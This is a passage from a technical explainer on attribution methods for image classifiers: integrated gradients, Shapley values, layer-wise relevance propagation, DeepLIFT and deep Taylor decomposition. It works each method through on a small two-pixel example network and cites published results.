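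*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) does this to a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, but heatmaps computed from its class scores highlight the upper left corner whatever the image shows. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities do not change. Heatmaps computed from the difference between two class scores do not change either, because g cancels.

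Ordinary training does not deliberately add such a function, but the gradients of ordinary networks often highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because a class score can also act as an estimate, on a logarithmic scale, of how common an image is within its class. To test this, they added a training term that improved the estimate in networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The gradients became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the estimate worse made the gradients less structured. If their explanation is right, a recognisable object in a gradient map may reflect what images of the class typically look like more than how the network tells that class from the others.

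## Sums measured from a reference image

A template describes how the score responds to tiny changes in an image, but people who ask about a decision usually want to know what the score would have been without a particular pixel's content. A network's first layer needs a number for every pixel, so an attribution method cannot leave a pixel out and has to give it another value. Taylor expansion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all take that value from a reference image, but differ in how they get from the reference to the image being explained.

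### Taylor expansion around a root point

Bach and colleagues choose the reference by its score. Their classifier is most uncertain at a score of zero, so they look for a root point x₀, an image near x with f(x₀) = 0. They then estimate the score of x from the gradient at the root point:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀)

The first term is zero, so pixel i's share is its difference from the root point times the derivative there. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the score's slope as constant from x₀ to x. If the slope changes between those points, the map does not add up to the score.

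Gradient times input uses the derivative at x instead. Bach and colleagues object that this gradient may not point towards images that the classifier would classify differently, because it may lead to a nearby peak or dip where the classifier still gives the same answer.

One way to find a root point is to start from other images, such as unlabelled test images, with scores of the opposite sign to x's. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the straight line from x to such an image, and a program can close in on that point by repeatedly halving the interval. Each comparison image gives one root point. One can keep the one with the smallest error or average over several with small errors.

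The two-pixel network has root points but no negative scores. The root point closest to the image (2, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), where both hidden units are about to switch on. The gradient has no single value at that corner, but on the side facing the image the template is (3, 1). The shares are therefore 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which add up to 5 because no unit switches between the root point and the image.

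The black image (0, 0) is also a root point, but it gives a much worse answer. The template there, taken on the side facing the image being explained, is (1, −1), so the shares are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, which leaves an error of 4, because the first hidden unit is off at the black image and switches on between there and the image being explained.

A root point close to the image keeps the error small, but in a large network it may be useless as a comparison. Bach and colleagues note that a search near the image can find a root point that looks the same as the original to a person, so the map explains only an invisible difference. A line search towards the nearest image of another class soon reaches points that don't resemble photographs, because natural photographs are so sparse in the space of all images.

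The method worked better on handwritten digits, with a blank tile as the reference image. The network classified 98.25% of MNIST test digits correctly. In the map for a "7", most of the positive evidence was in the upper part, especially the horizontal bar. Bach and colleagues also explained the network's "3" score for an image of a "5". The strokes common to both digits were positive, and the upright stroke at the top left, which a "3" lacks, was negative.

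Taylor expansion can also be applied to only one stage of a classifier. In one experiment, an older type of classifier, trained to tell polygons from circles, first summarised each image as a list of local features. Taylor expansion divided the score among the features, and other rules divided each feature's share among the pixels. Pixels near polygons got positive values and pixels near circles got weakly negative ones, although the training labels did not include the shapes' locations. A later method, deep Taylor decomposition, expands each layer of a network separately.

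### Integrated gradients

Instead of relying on the gradient at one point, integrated gradients averages the gradients at all the images on the straight line from the reference x′ to x:

Tᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

If the reference is black, the images on the line are dimmed copies of x, from t = 0 (black) to t = 1 (full brightness). *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors. The integral is the pixel's average weight along the line, and the factor in front is the pixel's distance from the reference.

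The proof of completeness takes three steps. Let g(t) be the score of the image at position t on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), on the left and the sum of the map on the right.

For the image (2, 1) and a black reference, the line consists of the images (2t, t). The second hidden unit is on throughout, and the first switches on when 3t exceeds 1. The template is therefore (1, −1) for the first third of the line and (3, 1) for the rest:

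T₁ = 2 × (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 3) = 14/3

T₂ = 1 × (⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × 1) = 1/3

These add up to 5 with no constant left over. Gradient times input gave (6, 1) and a constant of −2, because it used the template (3, 1) for the whole distance. Averaging the gradient along the line also gives a sensible answer for 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where gradient times input gave 0 at x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the input's share is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the score.

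The proof requires the derivative to exist at almost every point of the line. A ReLU network usually satisfies this, because the line crosses the places where units switch on or off and does not run along them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out exceptions. In the two-pixel network, for example, the second unit receives exactly zero along the whole line from a black reference to the image (2, 2). Software normally sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, which gives the map (3, 3). Setting it to 1 would give (5, 1), which also adds up to the score of 6.

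For a large network, a program replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced images. In the two-pixel network, the approximation improves as follows:

| Steps m | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1) | 7 |
| 4 | (5, 0.5) | 5.5 |
| 10 | (4.8, 0.4) | 5.2 |
| 100 | (4.68, 0.34) | 5.02 |
| Exact | (4.67, 0.33) | 5 |

With a black reference, the one-step version is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, a user can check the sum against the difference between the two scores and add steps if the sum is off.

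Some steps contribute more than others. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used 500 steps to explain the decisions of Inception V4, a photograph classifier. As they brightened a photograph from black, the score of the correct class rose while the image was still very dim, then levelled off. Most of the map therefore came from gradients at dim images. The gradient at the full image would not have reflected this rise, which is the main practical reason for integrating.

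### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When the players are pixels, the calculation starts from the reference image and switches the pixels to their values in x one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so a pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

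In the two-pixel network, the pixels can be added to a black image in two orders. The scores are f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 4, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(2, 1) = 5. If the first pixel is added first, it raises the score by 4 and the second raises it by 1. If the second is added first, it leaves the score unchanged and the first raises it by 5. The average contributions are 4.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, which coincidentally match the Taylor map from the nearest root point.

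For n pixels, let v(S) be the score when the pixels in the set S have their values from x and the others have their reference values. Then

Tᵢ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain pixel i. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the pixels in S come before pixel i.

An exact calculation requires the score of every possible set of inputs, which takes 2ⁿ evaluations of the network for n inputs. A 784-pixel digit would require about 10²³⁶ evaluations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 inputs, or about a million evaluations.

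The simplest way to reduce the computation is to average over a random sample of orders. The changes along any order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the map is complete even after a single order, but its individual values may be far off. Halving their typical error takes four times as many orders. Each order requires one evaluation per pixel, or 10,000 for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

KernelSHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, samples sets of pixels instead of orders. It computes the score for each sampled set and fits a formula that adds a fixed amount for each pixel in the set. The fit gives the most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the fitted amounts would equal the Shapley values if the sample contained every set. Other researchers train networks to predict Shapley values, so that most of the computation happens before anyone asks for an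 explanation.

Another way to save computation is to divide the image into regions and treat each region as one player. With 12 regions, an exact calculation takes 4,096 evaluations, but the choice of regions affects the answer. For example, if the score is x₁x₂x₃, all three pixels are 1 and the reference is black, each pixel's Shapley value is 1/3, because all three are needed. If the first two pixels form one region, that region and the third pixel get 1/2 each, although the first two pixels got a total of 2/3 as separate players. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because a region's share is always the sum of its pixels' shares, wherever the boundaries are.

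Even with regions, Shapley-style methods require heavy computation for large images and may spread credit thinly over regions with related content, according to *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own algorithm ranks regions by how quickly inserting them restores the network's response, but it does not divide the score among them. In the paper's experiments, it nearly matched an exhaustive step-by-step search with far fewer evaluations, because it does not rescore every remaining region at each step.

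Shapley values and integrated gradients also differ in how they divide an interaction between inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate this with a function that raises one input to the 100th power and multiplies the result by a second input. If both inputs go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of the score. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the product is zero if either is missing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients split more equitable, but the Shapley split is just as reasonable if the question is what happens when an input is absent altogether.

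### The reference as part of the question

A uniform grey image, (1, 1), whose score is 2, can replace the black reference. The image (2, 1) has the same second pixel, so only the first pixel changes along the line between them. The template is (3, 1) all along this line, so integrated gradients gives the map (3, 0), which sums to 3. Shapley values give the same map.

The earlier map, (14/3, 1/3), splits the difference between the image's score of 5 and a black image's score of 0. The new map uses a grey image, which scores 2, so it splits a difference of only 3. The second pixel gets 1/3 in the earlier map and nothing in the new one because the reference image is different.

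A black image is a common default reference, but it gives every black pixel a share of zero, as gradient times input does. In the killer whale photograph that Sturmfels and colleagues tested, the map did not highlight the black parts of the whale. They found that with any uniform reference, pixels of the reference colour got no credit, even when they belonged to the main object.

This can be misleading, as the two-pixel network shows. The image (0.5, 0) scores 0.5 because its first pixel is brighter than its second, and this difference switches on the second hidden unit. With a black reference, the map is (0.5, 0), so the bright pixel gets all the credit. With a reference of (0.5, 0.5), which also scores 0, the map is (0, 0.5), so the dark pixel gets all the credit. Each map credits only one pixel, although the network detects a contrast between the two.

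Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to a uniform colour:

- **Maximum distance:** each pixel takes the permitted value farthest from its own. No pixel matches the reference, but the reference is a kind of negative of the image and so still contains much of its information.
- **Blur:** the reference is a blurred copy of the image. This resembles what people mean by missing detail, but pixels similar to their neighbours change little and tend to get small shares, while edges get large ones.
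- **Uniform noise:** each pixel takes a random value. Some pixels will happen to be close to their random values and will drop out of the map.
- **Gaussian noise:** the reference is the image itself with noise added. It has the same problem with chance matches.

Averaging the maps from many random references removes the chance matches. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages over references drawn from a distribution, usually the training images. The averaged map sums to the image's score minus the average score of the references. For the two-pixel image, averaging the maps from the black and grey references gives (3.83, 0.17), which sums to 4, the image's score of 5 minus the average reference score of 1.

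The choice of distribution now matters as much as the choice of a single image did. If the references are slightly noisy copies of x, the map explains only the difference between x and its close neighbours, which may be almost nothing. *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, a 2023 paper, reports that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background when the references are training images. This is probably because two photographs differ in their backgrounds as much as in their objects, so the background pixels change a lot from one to the other.

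*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, published in 2026, measured the effect of the reference using 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 network. Its measure, DiffID, is high if inserting a map's top-ranked pixels raises the network's score quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. Guided integrated gradients uses a path that adapts to the network's gradients. The paper's own method, spectral integrated gradients, uses a path that goes from coarse to fine detail.

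| Method | Black (zero) | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, switching the reference from black to a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled the result. But each method did best with a different reference, so the table does not show which reference is best in general. The test also has to replace the pixels it deletes, which may favour some references over others.

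In medical images, the purpose of the explanation can guide the choice of reference. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, a paper from 2025, studies a classifier that detects tumours in microscope slides of tissue, using lists of features computed from small patches. As a reference, a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning, the average over the data set is skewed towards the more common class, and a random sample may come from the same class as the slide. The paper therefore compares tumour slides with patches from tumour-free ones and reports clearer maps. This reference suits a pathologist, who wants to know what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue.

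Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero, so that the map accounts for almost the whole score. They add that a low score is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope to make its "elephant" score zero, and a map measured from that photograph would partly explain the alteration. Nearby root points have the same problem. Their remedy is a reference that contains no signal, such as a black image or pure noise. *FRInGe* (2026) again chooses the reference by the classifier's output, but defines it as a set of predicted probabilities, which avoids having to decide what an empty image looks like.

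### What the uniqueness theorems establish

Shapley values and integrated gradients are each provably the only method that satisfies a certain set of conditions. For Shapley values, the conditions are completeness, symmetry, the dummy condition and linearity, all applied to the table of scores v(S).

The proof splits this table into simple games, each of which has a fixed value if all the pixels in some group are present and zero otherwise. The dummy condition gives zero to pixels outside the group, and symmetry and completeness require the pixels inside it to share the value equally. By linearity, each pixel's attribution is the sum of its shares across the games. In the two-pixel network with a black reference, the first pixel alone contributes 4, the second alone contributes 0, and having both adds 1. Splitting that 1 equally gives (4.5, 0.5) again.

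The theorem assumes that v is already defined, so it does not determine what should replace a missing pixel. Sarpong and Commey cite Sundararajan and Najmi, who catalogue four definitions of v in use that produce different Shapley values even in simple examples.

The original uniqueness argument for integrated gradients relied on a theorem about dividing the cost of a shared project. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* explains that the two settings differ in important ways, in particular because a larger order does not normally reduce a project's cost, whereas a brighter pixel can lower a score. The symmetry part of the argument also had a gap, because a rule can use a straight path whenever two pixels match each other in both the image and the reference, and a bent path otherwise, without violating symmetry. Affine scale invariance closes this gap by requiring the path to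 have the same shape for every image and reference.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that three further sets of conditions also lead to integrated gradients. The distinctive condition in each is:

- **Proportionality:** if the score depends only on the sum of the pixel values and the reference is black, the shares are proportional to the pixel values.
- **Symmetric monotonicity:** if one score never rises faster with pixel i than another score does with pixel j, then pixel i's share per unit of change is no larger than pixel j's. A pixel that equals its reference value gets zero.
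- **Distribution of monomials:** in a product of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, each input's share is proportional to its power. Smooth functions then follow, because such products can approximate them.

The first hidden unit of the two-pixel network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows what proportionality requires. For the image (2, 1), its output is 2. Integrated gradients divides this into 4/3 and 2/3, in the same proportion as the pixel values. Shapley values divide it into 1.5 and 0.5, because the first pixel can switch the unit on alone and the second cannot. Proportionality rules out the Shapley division, but someone who cares which pixel can switch the unit on alone may prefer it.

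The theorems are useful because people who disagree about heatmaps can examine and debate the conditions instead. They do not show that everyone should accept those conditions, and because they hold for any reference image, they cannot help to choose one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely, and suggest using the conditions to decide where integrated gradients is appropriate.

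### Images unlike any in training

All these methods depend on the network's scores or gradients for artificial images. To compute Shapley values, a program feeds the network images that combine some pixels from a photograph with others from the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that such mixtures may be very different from anything in the training data and could produce artefacts. Training does little to ensure that a network responds sensibly to an image in which half the pixels of a dog are scattered over a black square.

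The same objection applies to integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that a line from a black reference also begins outside the range of the training data, even though a dimmed photograph looks more natural than a patchwork. Sturmfels and colleagues found the largest gradients in that part of the line, so the images least like the training data can have the most influence on the map. One response is to change the path, as in blur integrated gradients, which starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

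A more radical response is to stop using fixed replacement values. The conditional version of Shapley values defines v(S) as the average score over realistic images that match x at the pixels in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a random image from the data distribution. If S contains the left half of a dog, the average is over plausible images with that left half, most of which also show the rest of the dog on the right.

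In practice, someone has to estimate what the missing pixels could look like for every set S in the calculation. This requires a good statistical model of images, and errors in that model become errors in the map.

Conditional Shapley values can also credit a pixel that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = 3x₁, so the second pixel has no effect. In the data, the pixels are either both 0 or both 2, with equal probability. The image (2, 2) scores 6, while the average score is 3. Knowing either pixel reveals the other, so either one alone raises the expected score from 3 to 6. Each pixel therefore gets a conditional Shapley value of 1.5. Drawing missing pixels independently of the remaining ones gives Shapley values of 3 and 0, but it also produces images such as (0, 2), which never occur in the data.

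Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved debate over this choice. Janzing and colleagues argue that using conditional values confuses association with causation, and they recommend independent replacement in almost all cases. Aas and colleagues, who work on risk management, prefer conditional values because independent replacement can give implausibly large shares to closely related inputs. Frye and colleagues propose a compromise that uses only realistic replacements.

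The conditional version can credit pixels that a classifier doesn't use, which is a drawback when checking what the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises boats only by the water around them, the boat's pixels can still get credit, because a visible boat makes water likely. A user looking for this kind of fault could then miss it in the map.

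## Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the classifier's score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units according to what they contributed for that image. It needs only the image it explains, without a reference image or other artificial images. Producing a map takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

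### The algorithm

A unit's share of the score is its relevance. Let aᵢ be the output of unit i, or the pixel value if i is a pixel, and let Rⱼ be the relevance of unit j in the next layer up. Before ReLU, unit j receives

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the score unit a relevance of f(x).
2. Divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that input i receives (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ from unit j.
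3. Add up what each input receives from all the units it feeds into.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one layer further down, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

For the image (2, 1), the hidden units of the two-pixel network output 2 and 1. They contribute 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1 to the score of 5, so their relevances are 4 and 1. The next step divides these between the pixels and the bias term:

| | From the first unit | From the second unit | Total |
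|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 4 × 2/2 = 4 | 1 × 2/1 = 2 | 6 |
| Second pixel | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 × (−1)/1 = −1 | 1 |
| Bias term | 4 × (−1)/2 = −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Total relevance stays at 5 from layer to layer, a property called conservation, but only if the bias term counts as an input. The real inputs of unit j together receive Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). For the first hidden unit that is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the pixels get 2 more than the unit had and the bias term gets −2. A positive bias term would instead absorb relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias term's relevance among the inputs if necessary. Splitting the −2 equally between the two pixels gives the map (5, 0).

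LRP is defined by a conservation constraint and has no fixed formula. Each unit's relevance must equal the sum of what it receives from the layer above, and the unit must pass all of it to the layer below. Many formulas satisfy this constraint, including the same-sign rule for linear classifiers, so LRP is a family of methods that can produce different maps.

The formula in step 2 contains no derivatives, so it also works for units whose output jumps or has corners. The shape of the activation function affects how much relevance a unit receives, but not how that relevance is divided among its inputs. Max-pooling layers pass all the relevance to the largest input. Attention and normalisation layers need their own rules.

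### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero even when the contributions are large. For the image (2, 1.99), the second hidden unit receives 2 − 1.99 = 0.01 and has a relevance of 0.01. The rule splits this into 2 for the first pixel and −1.99 for the second, so a unit that hardly affects the score has a large effect on the map.

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator if zⱼ is positive and subtracts it if zⱼ is negative. With ε = 0.1 at the second hidden unit, the shares shrink to 0.18 and −0.18. They also go smoothly to zero as the unit approaches the point where it switches off, so the map no longer jumps there. However, ε introduces another leak, absorbing about 0.009 of the unit's relevance of 0.01. A very large ε would absorb all the relevance in the network.

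The alpha-beta rule avoids small denominators by treating positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation that most later papers use, input i receives from unit j

[α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / zⱼ⁻] · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ is the size of the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. The denominators are the sums of these quantities over all inputs, including the bias term. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the magnitude of a share can't exceed α times the magnitude of the unit's relevance.

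With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. In the two-pixel network, the rule divides the first hidden unit's relevance of 4 in a 2 to 1 ratio, giving the pixels 8/3 and 4/3. All the second unit's relevance goes to the first pixel, because the second pixel's weight to that unit is negative. The map is (11/3, 4/3), which adds up to 5. The bias term receives no relevance, because it is negative and the rule ignores it. But the map doesn't show that the second pixel lowers the second unit's activation.

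A common choice that keeps negative evidence is α = 2 and β = 1. Applied to the hidden units, it gives the map (22/3, 5/3) and assigns −4 to the bias term. The score unit still needs the basic rule because it has no negative inputs. With α = 2, it would pass on twice its relevance, and the β term would subtract nothing.

Bach and colleagues originally wrote the condition as α + β = 1, with the opposite sign for β. Their example, α = β = ½, gives both pixels a share of +0.5 from the second hidden unit, even though the second pixel lowers that unit's output. The same-sign rule has this flaw too, and the later convention avoids it by requiring β to be zero or positive.

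### Classifiers built on visual words

In 2015 many image classifiers were not neural networks, and Bach and colleagues designed LRP for those too. A "bag of words" classifier first describes many small regions of the image with lists of numbers, called local features. It then matches these with a fixed vocabulary of typical features, called visual words, and adds up the matches for each word. It computes the score by comparing these totals with those of training images.

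LRP reverses the three stages:

- **From the score to the visual words.** Some comparison functions are sums over words, so the score splits exactly and each word also gets an equal part of the bias term. For other smooth functions, Taylor expansion gives an approximate split.
- **From the words to the local features.** Each local feature gets a part of a word's relevance in proportion to how strongly it matched the word. A word without any match can still affect the score, because its absence may distinguish the image from training images that contain it. All local features share its relevance equally.
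- **From the local features to the pixels.** Each local feature's relevance is spread evenly over the pixels in its region.

The last stage limits the resolution. In the experiment with polygons and circles, the larger regions were 36 pixels wide, so pixels near a shape also received relevance.

### Why the basic rule gives gradient times input

The basic rule's map for the two-pixel network, (6, 1) with −2 for the bias term, equals the gradient times input map. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues prove in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) that the two maps are equal for every network with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU.

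The proof is short if we follow relevance per unit of output, cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ. An active ReLU unit outputs exactly what it receives, so aⱼ = zⱼ. Dividing the basic rule by aᵢ then gives

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

where the sum runs over the active units that i feeds into. At the score, c = 1. The backward pass that computes derivatives starts from the same value and uses the same formula, so cᵢ = ∂f/∂aᵢ. A pixel's relevance is therefore its value times its derivative. Inactive units output zero and receive no relevance, which matches their derivative of zero. In the two-pixel network, c is 2 and 1 at the hidden units and 3 and 1 at the pixels, and (3, 1) is the template.

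The proof requires the bias term in the denominator. Without it, the first hidden unit's relevance splits into 8/3 and 4/3, and the map becomes (14/3, 1/3). Bach and colleagues use this simpler denominator in an introductory example and add the bias term later in the paper.

For ReLU networks, the basic rule produces the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input, with the same jumps and the same large share of the score assigned to the bias terms. LRP produces a different map only when one of its other rules replaces the basic one.

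### DeepLIFT

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) present DeepLIFT, which combines the backward pass with a reference image. DeepLIFT first runs the reference through the network and records every unit's output. The backward pass then divides the difference between the image's score and the reference's score among the pixels, based on how much each unit's output differs from its reference output.

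DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with multipliers, which are contributions divided by differences. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the "rescale" rule uses the change in output divided by the change in input, Δh/Δz. Multipliers combine across layers by the chain rule, as derivatives do.

With a black reference, the input to the first hidden unit rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The second unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The pixels' multipliers are

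First pixel: 2 × 2/3 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 7/3

Second pixel: 2 × 2/3 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 1/3

Multiplying by the pixel values gives (14/3, 1/3), which adds up to 5, so nothing is assigned to the bias term. The ReLU's multiplier accounts for the bias because it is calculated by comparing the unit's output with and without the image.

The paper illustrates the advantage with a single ReLU that has a bias term of −10. If its input is 10.1, the output is 0.1. Gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias term, but just below 10 it assigns zero to both. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero assigns 0.1 to the input, and this amount rises gradually from zero as the input passes 10.

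Integrated gradients also gave the map (14/3, 1/3). As the image brightens steadily from black, the input to each hidden unit changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average slope along the way is the total change in its output divided by the total change in its input, which is the DeepLIFT multiplier. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves more generally that the rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time.

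With a second hidden layer, the inputs to its units no longer change at a constant rate, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can disagree. Suppose the two-pixel network's score goes through another ReLU with a bias of −2, giving a new score of ReLU(5 − 2) = 3. The last ReLU's input rises from −2 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3. DeepLIFT multiplies the earlier map by 3/5 and gets (2.8, 0.2). On the straight line from black, the last ReLU switches on 4/7 of the way along, when the template is already (3, 1). Integrated gradients therefore gives 3/7 of (6, 1), or about (2.57, 0.43). Both maps add up to 3.

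DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients may need hundreds, but both have the problem of choosing a reference. Shrikumar and her co-authors used a black image for MNIST digits because the background there is black. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence. They point out that the rescale rule, like integrated gradients, gives all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately to get closer to Shapley values.

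### Deep Taylor decomposition

The basic, epsilon and alpha-beta rules began as heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive such rules from a general principle. They applied Taylor expansion to one unit at a time, because a root point for a single unit is much easier to find than one for the whole network.

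A hidden unit's relevance is zero when the unit is off, so a root point is a set of inputs at which it is about to switch on. Starting from the actual inputs, we can move in some direction v until we reach such a point. The Taylor formula then gives input i

[wᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼvₖ] · Rⱼ

The choice of direction determines the rule. The table shows three choices for the hidden units of the two-pixel network, starting from the image (2, 1):

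| Direction | Root points of the two units | Shares from the first unit | Shares from the second unit | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest way | (1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Shrink inputs with positive weights | (0.67, 0.33) and (1, 1) | 2.67 and 1.33 | 1 and 0 | (3.67, 1.33) |
| Darken the first pixel only | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 and 0 | 1 and 0 | (5, 0) |

Moving to the nearest root point gives the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Shrinking the inputs with positive weights gives the positive-only rule. Montavon and colleagues recommend this rule for layers that follow a ReLU, because ReLU outputs are never negative and the rule keeps the root point's values from becoming negative. For the first layer, they propose a rule that keeps pixel values within their permitted range by moving pixels with positive weights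 towards black and pixels with negative weights towards white.

Deep Taylor decomposition requires a map to be complete, meaning that its values add up to the classifier's score, and to contain no negative values. The second requirement assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class, which is a strong assumption for a method meant to explain decisions. The method's rules always satisfy both requirements for networks with one hidden layer and no positive bias terms. In one experiment, such a network looked for a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. The method's maps added up to the score, while ordinary Taylor expansion from a nearby root point left out a large part of it.

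Deeper networks need an approximation because the relevance of a unit in a middle layer depends on everything above it, which leaves its exact root points unknown. Montavon and colleagues treat this relevance as the unit's output times a positive constant, which lets them reuse the rules for one layer. The constant actually varies with the unit's inputs, but they argue that it does so only weakly.

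Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examine the remaining justification for the rules in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, and the rules do not ensure this. When they computed root points for 1,000 inputs to a small random network, every rule they tested placed some root points outside the input's region. Some root points also had the same network output as the original input, so comparing the two could not explain that output.

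Their main objection concerns how the expansions combine. Each one differentiates the relevance of the layer above, which itself contains that layer's root points. There are two cases:

- If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the derivatives combine into the ordinary gradient. The map is then the gradient times the difference between the image and its root point, plus any relevance left at the root point. For a black root point with no relevance, this is gradient times input.
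- If the root points move with the input, their own derivatives enter the formula. The theory restricts where a root point may lie but says almost nothing about how it should move, so these derivatives can take any value. A suitable choice can justify any map.

This removes a reason for trusting the positive-only map, though it does not prove the map wrong. The table shows the same freedom on a small scale, where the second pixel gets half the score, about a quarter of it, or none, depending on which of three admissible directions is chosen.

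Deep Taylor decomposition covered only α = 1. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the whole alpha-beta family from a game in which two players choose routes backwards through the network. Its derivation has a similar limit, since the paper acknowledges that the network's architecture does not single out one game and that other games may give other insights.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

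The positive-only rule also has a defect that shows up only in deeper networks. In the two-pixel network, it gives the first pixel 2/3 of the first hidden unit's relevance and all of the second hidden unit's relevance. The first pixel therefore gets between 2/3 and all of the score, regardless of how the score is divided between the hidden units.

In a deeper network with two units in every layer, where each layer divides relevance in these same fractions, the first pixel's share must be between 67% and 78% after two layers and between 74% and 78% after three. After ten, it is 75% to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, so the map would look the same whether the top of the network assigned all the relevance to one unit or all to the other.

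This happens because the fractions are never negative. Each layer takes weighted averages of a few fixed patterns, and averages of averages become increasingly alike. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of one pattern. The later layers then determine only the multiple, which is usually lost when a program rescales the map for display. The basic rule avoids this because its fractions can be negative, so contributions can cancel.

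Sixt and colleagues tested whether real networks are deep enough for this to matter. They used 200 images for each of three networks: a small one trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In one test, they started the backward pass from two random lists of relevances instead of the real one and measured how closely the results aligned. For most rules, the cosine similarity was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Even in the small network, which has six layers, the similarity for the positive-only rule was within a millionth of 1.

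| Converged towards one pattern | Did not converge |
|---|---|
| Positive-only rule (also used by deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop) | Basic LRP rule |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1 | Gradient |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution | DeepLIFT |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and RectGrad | |

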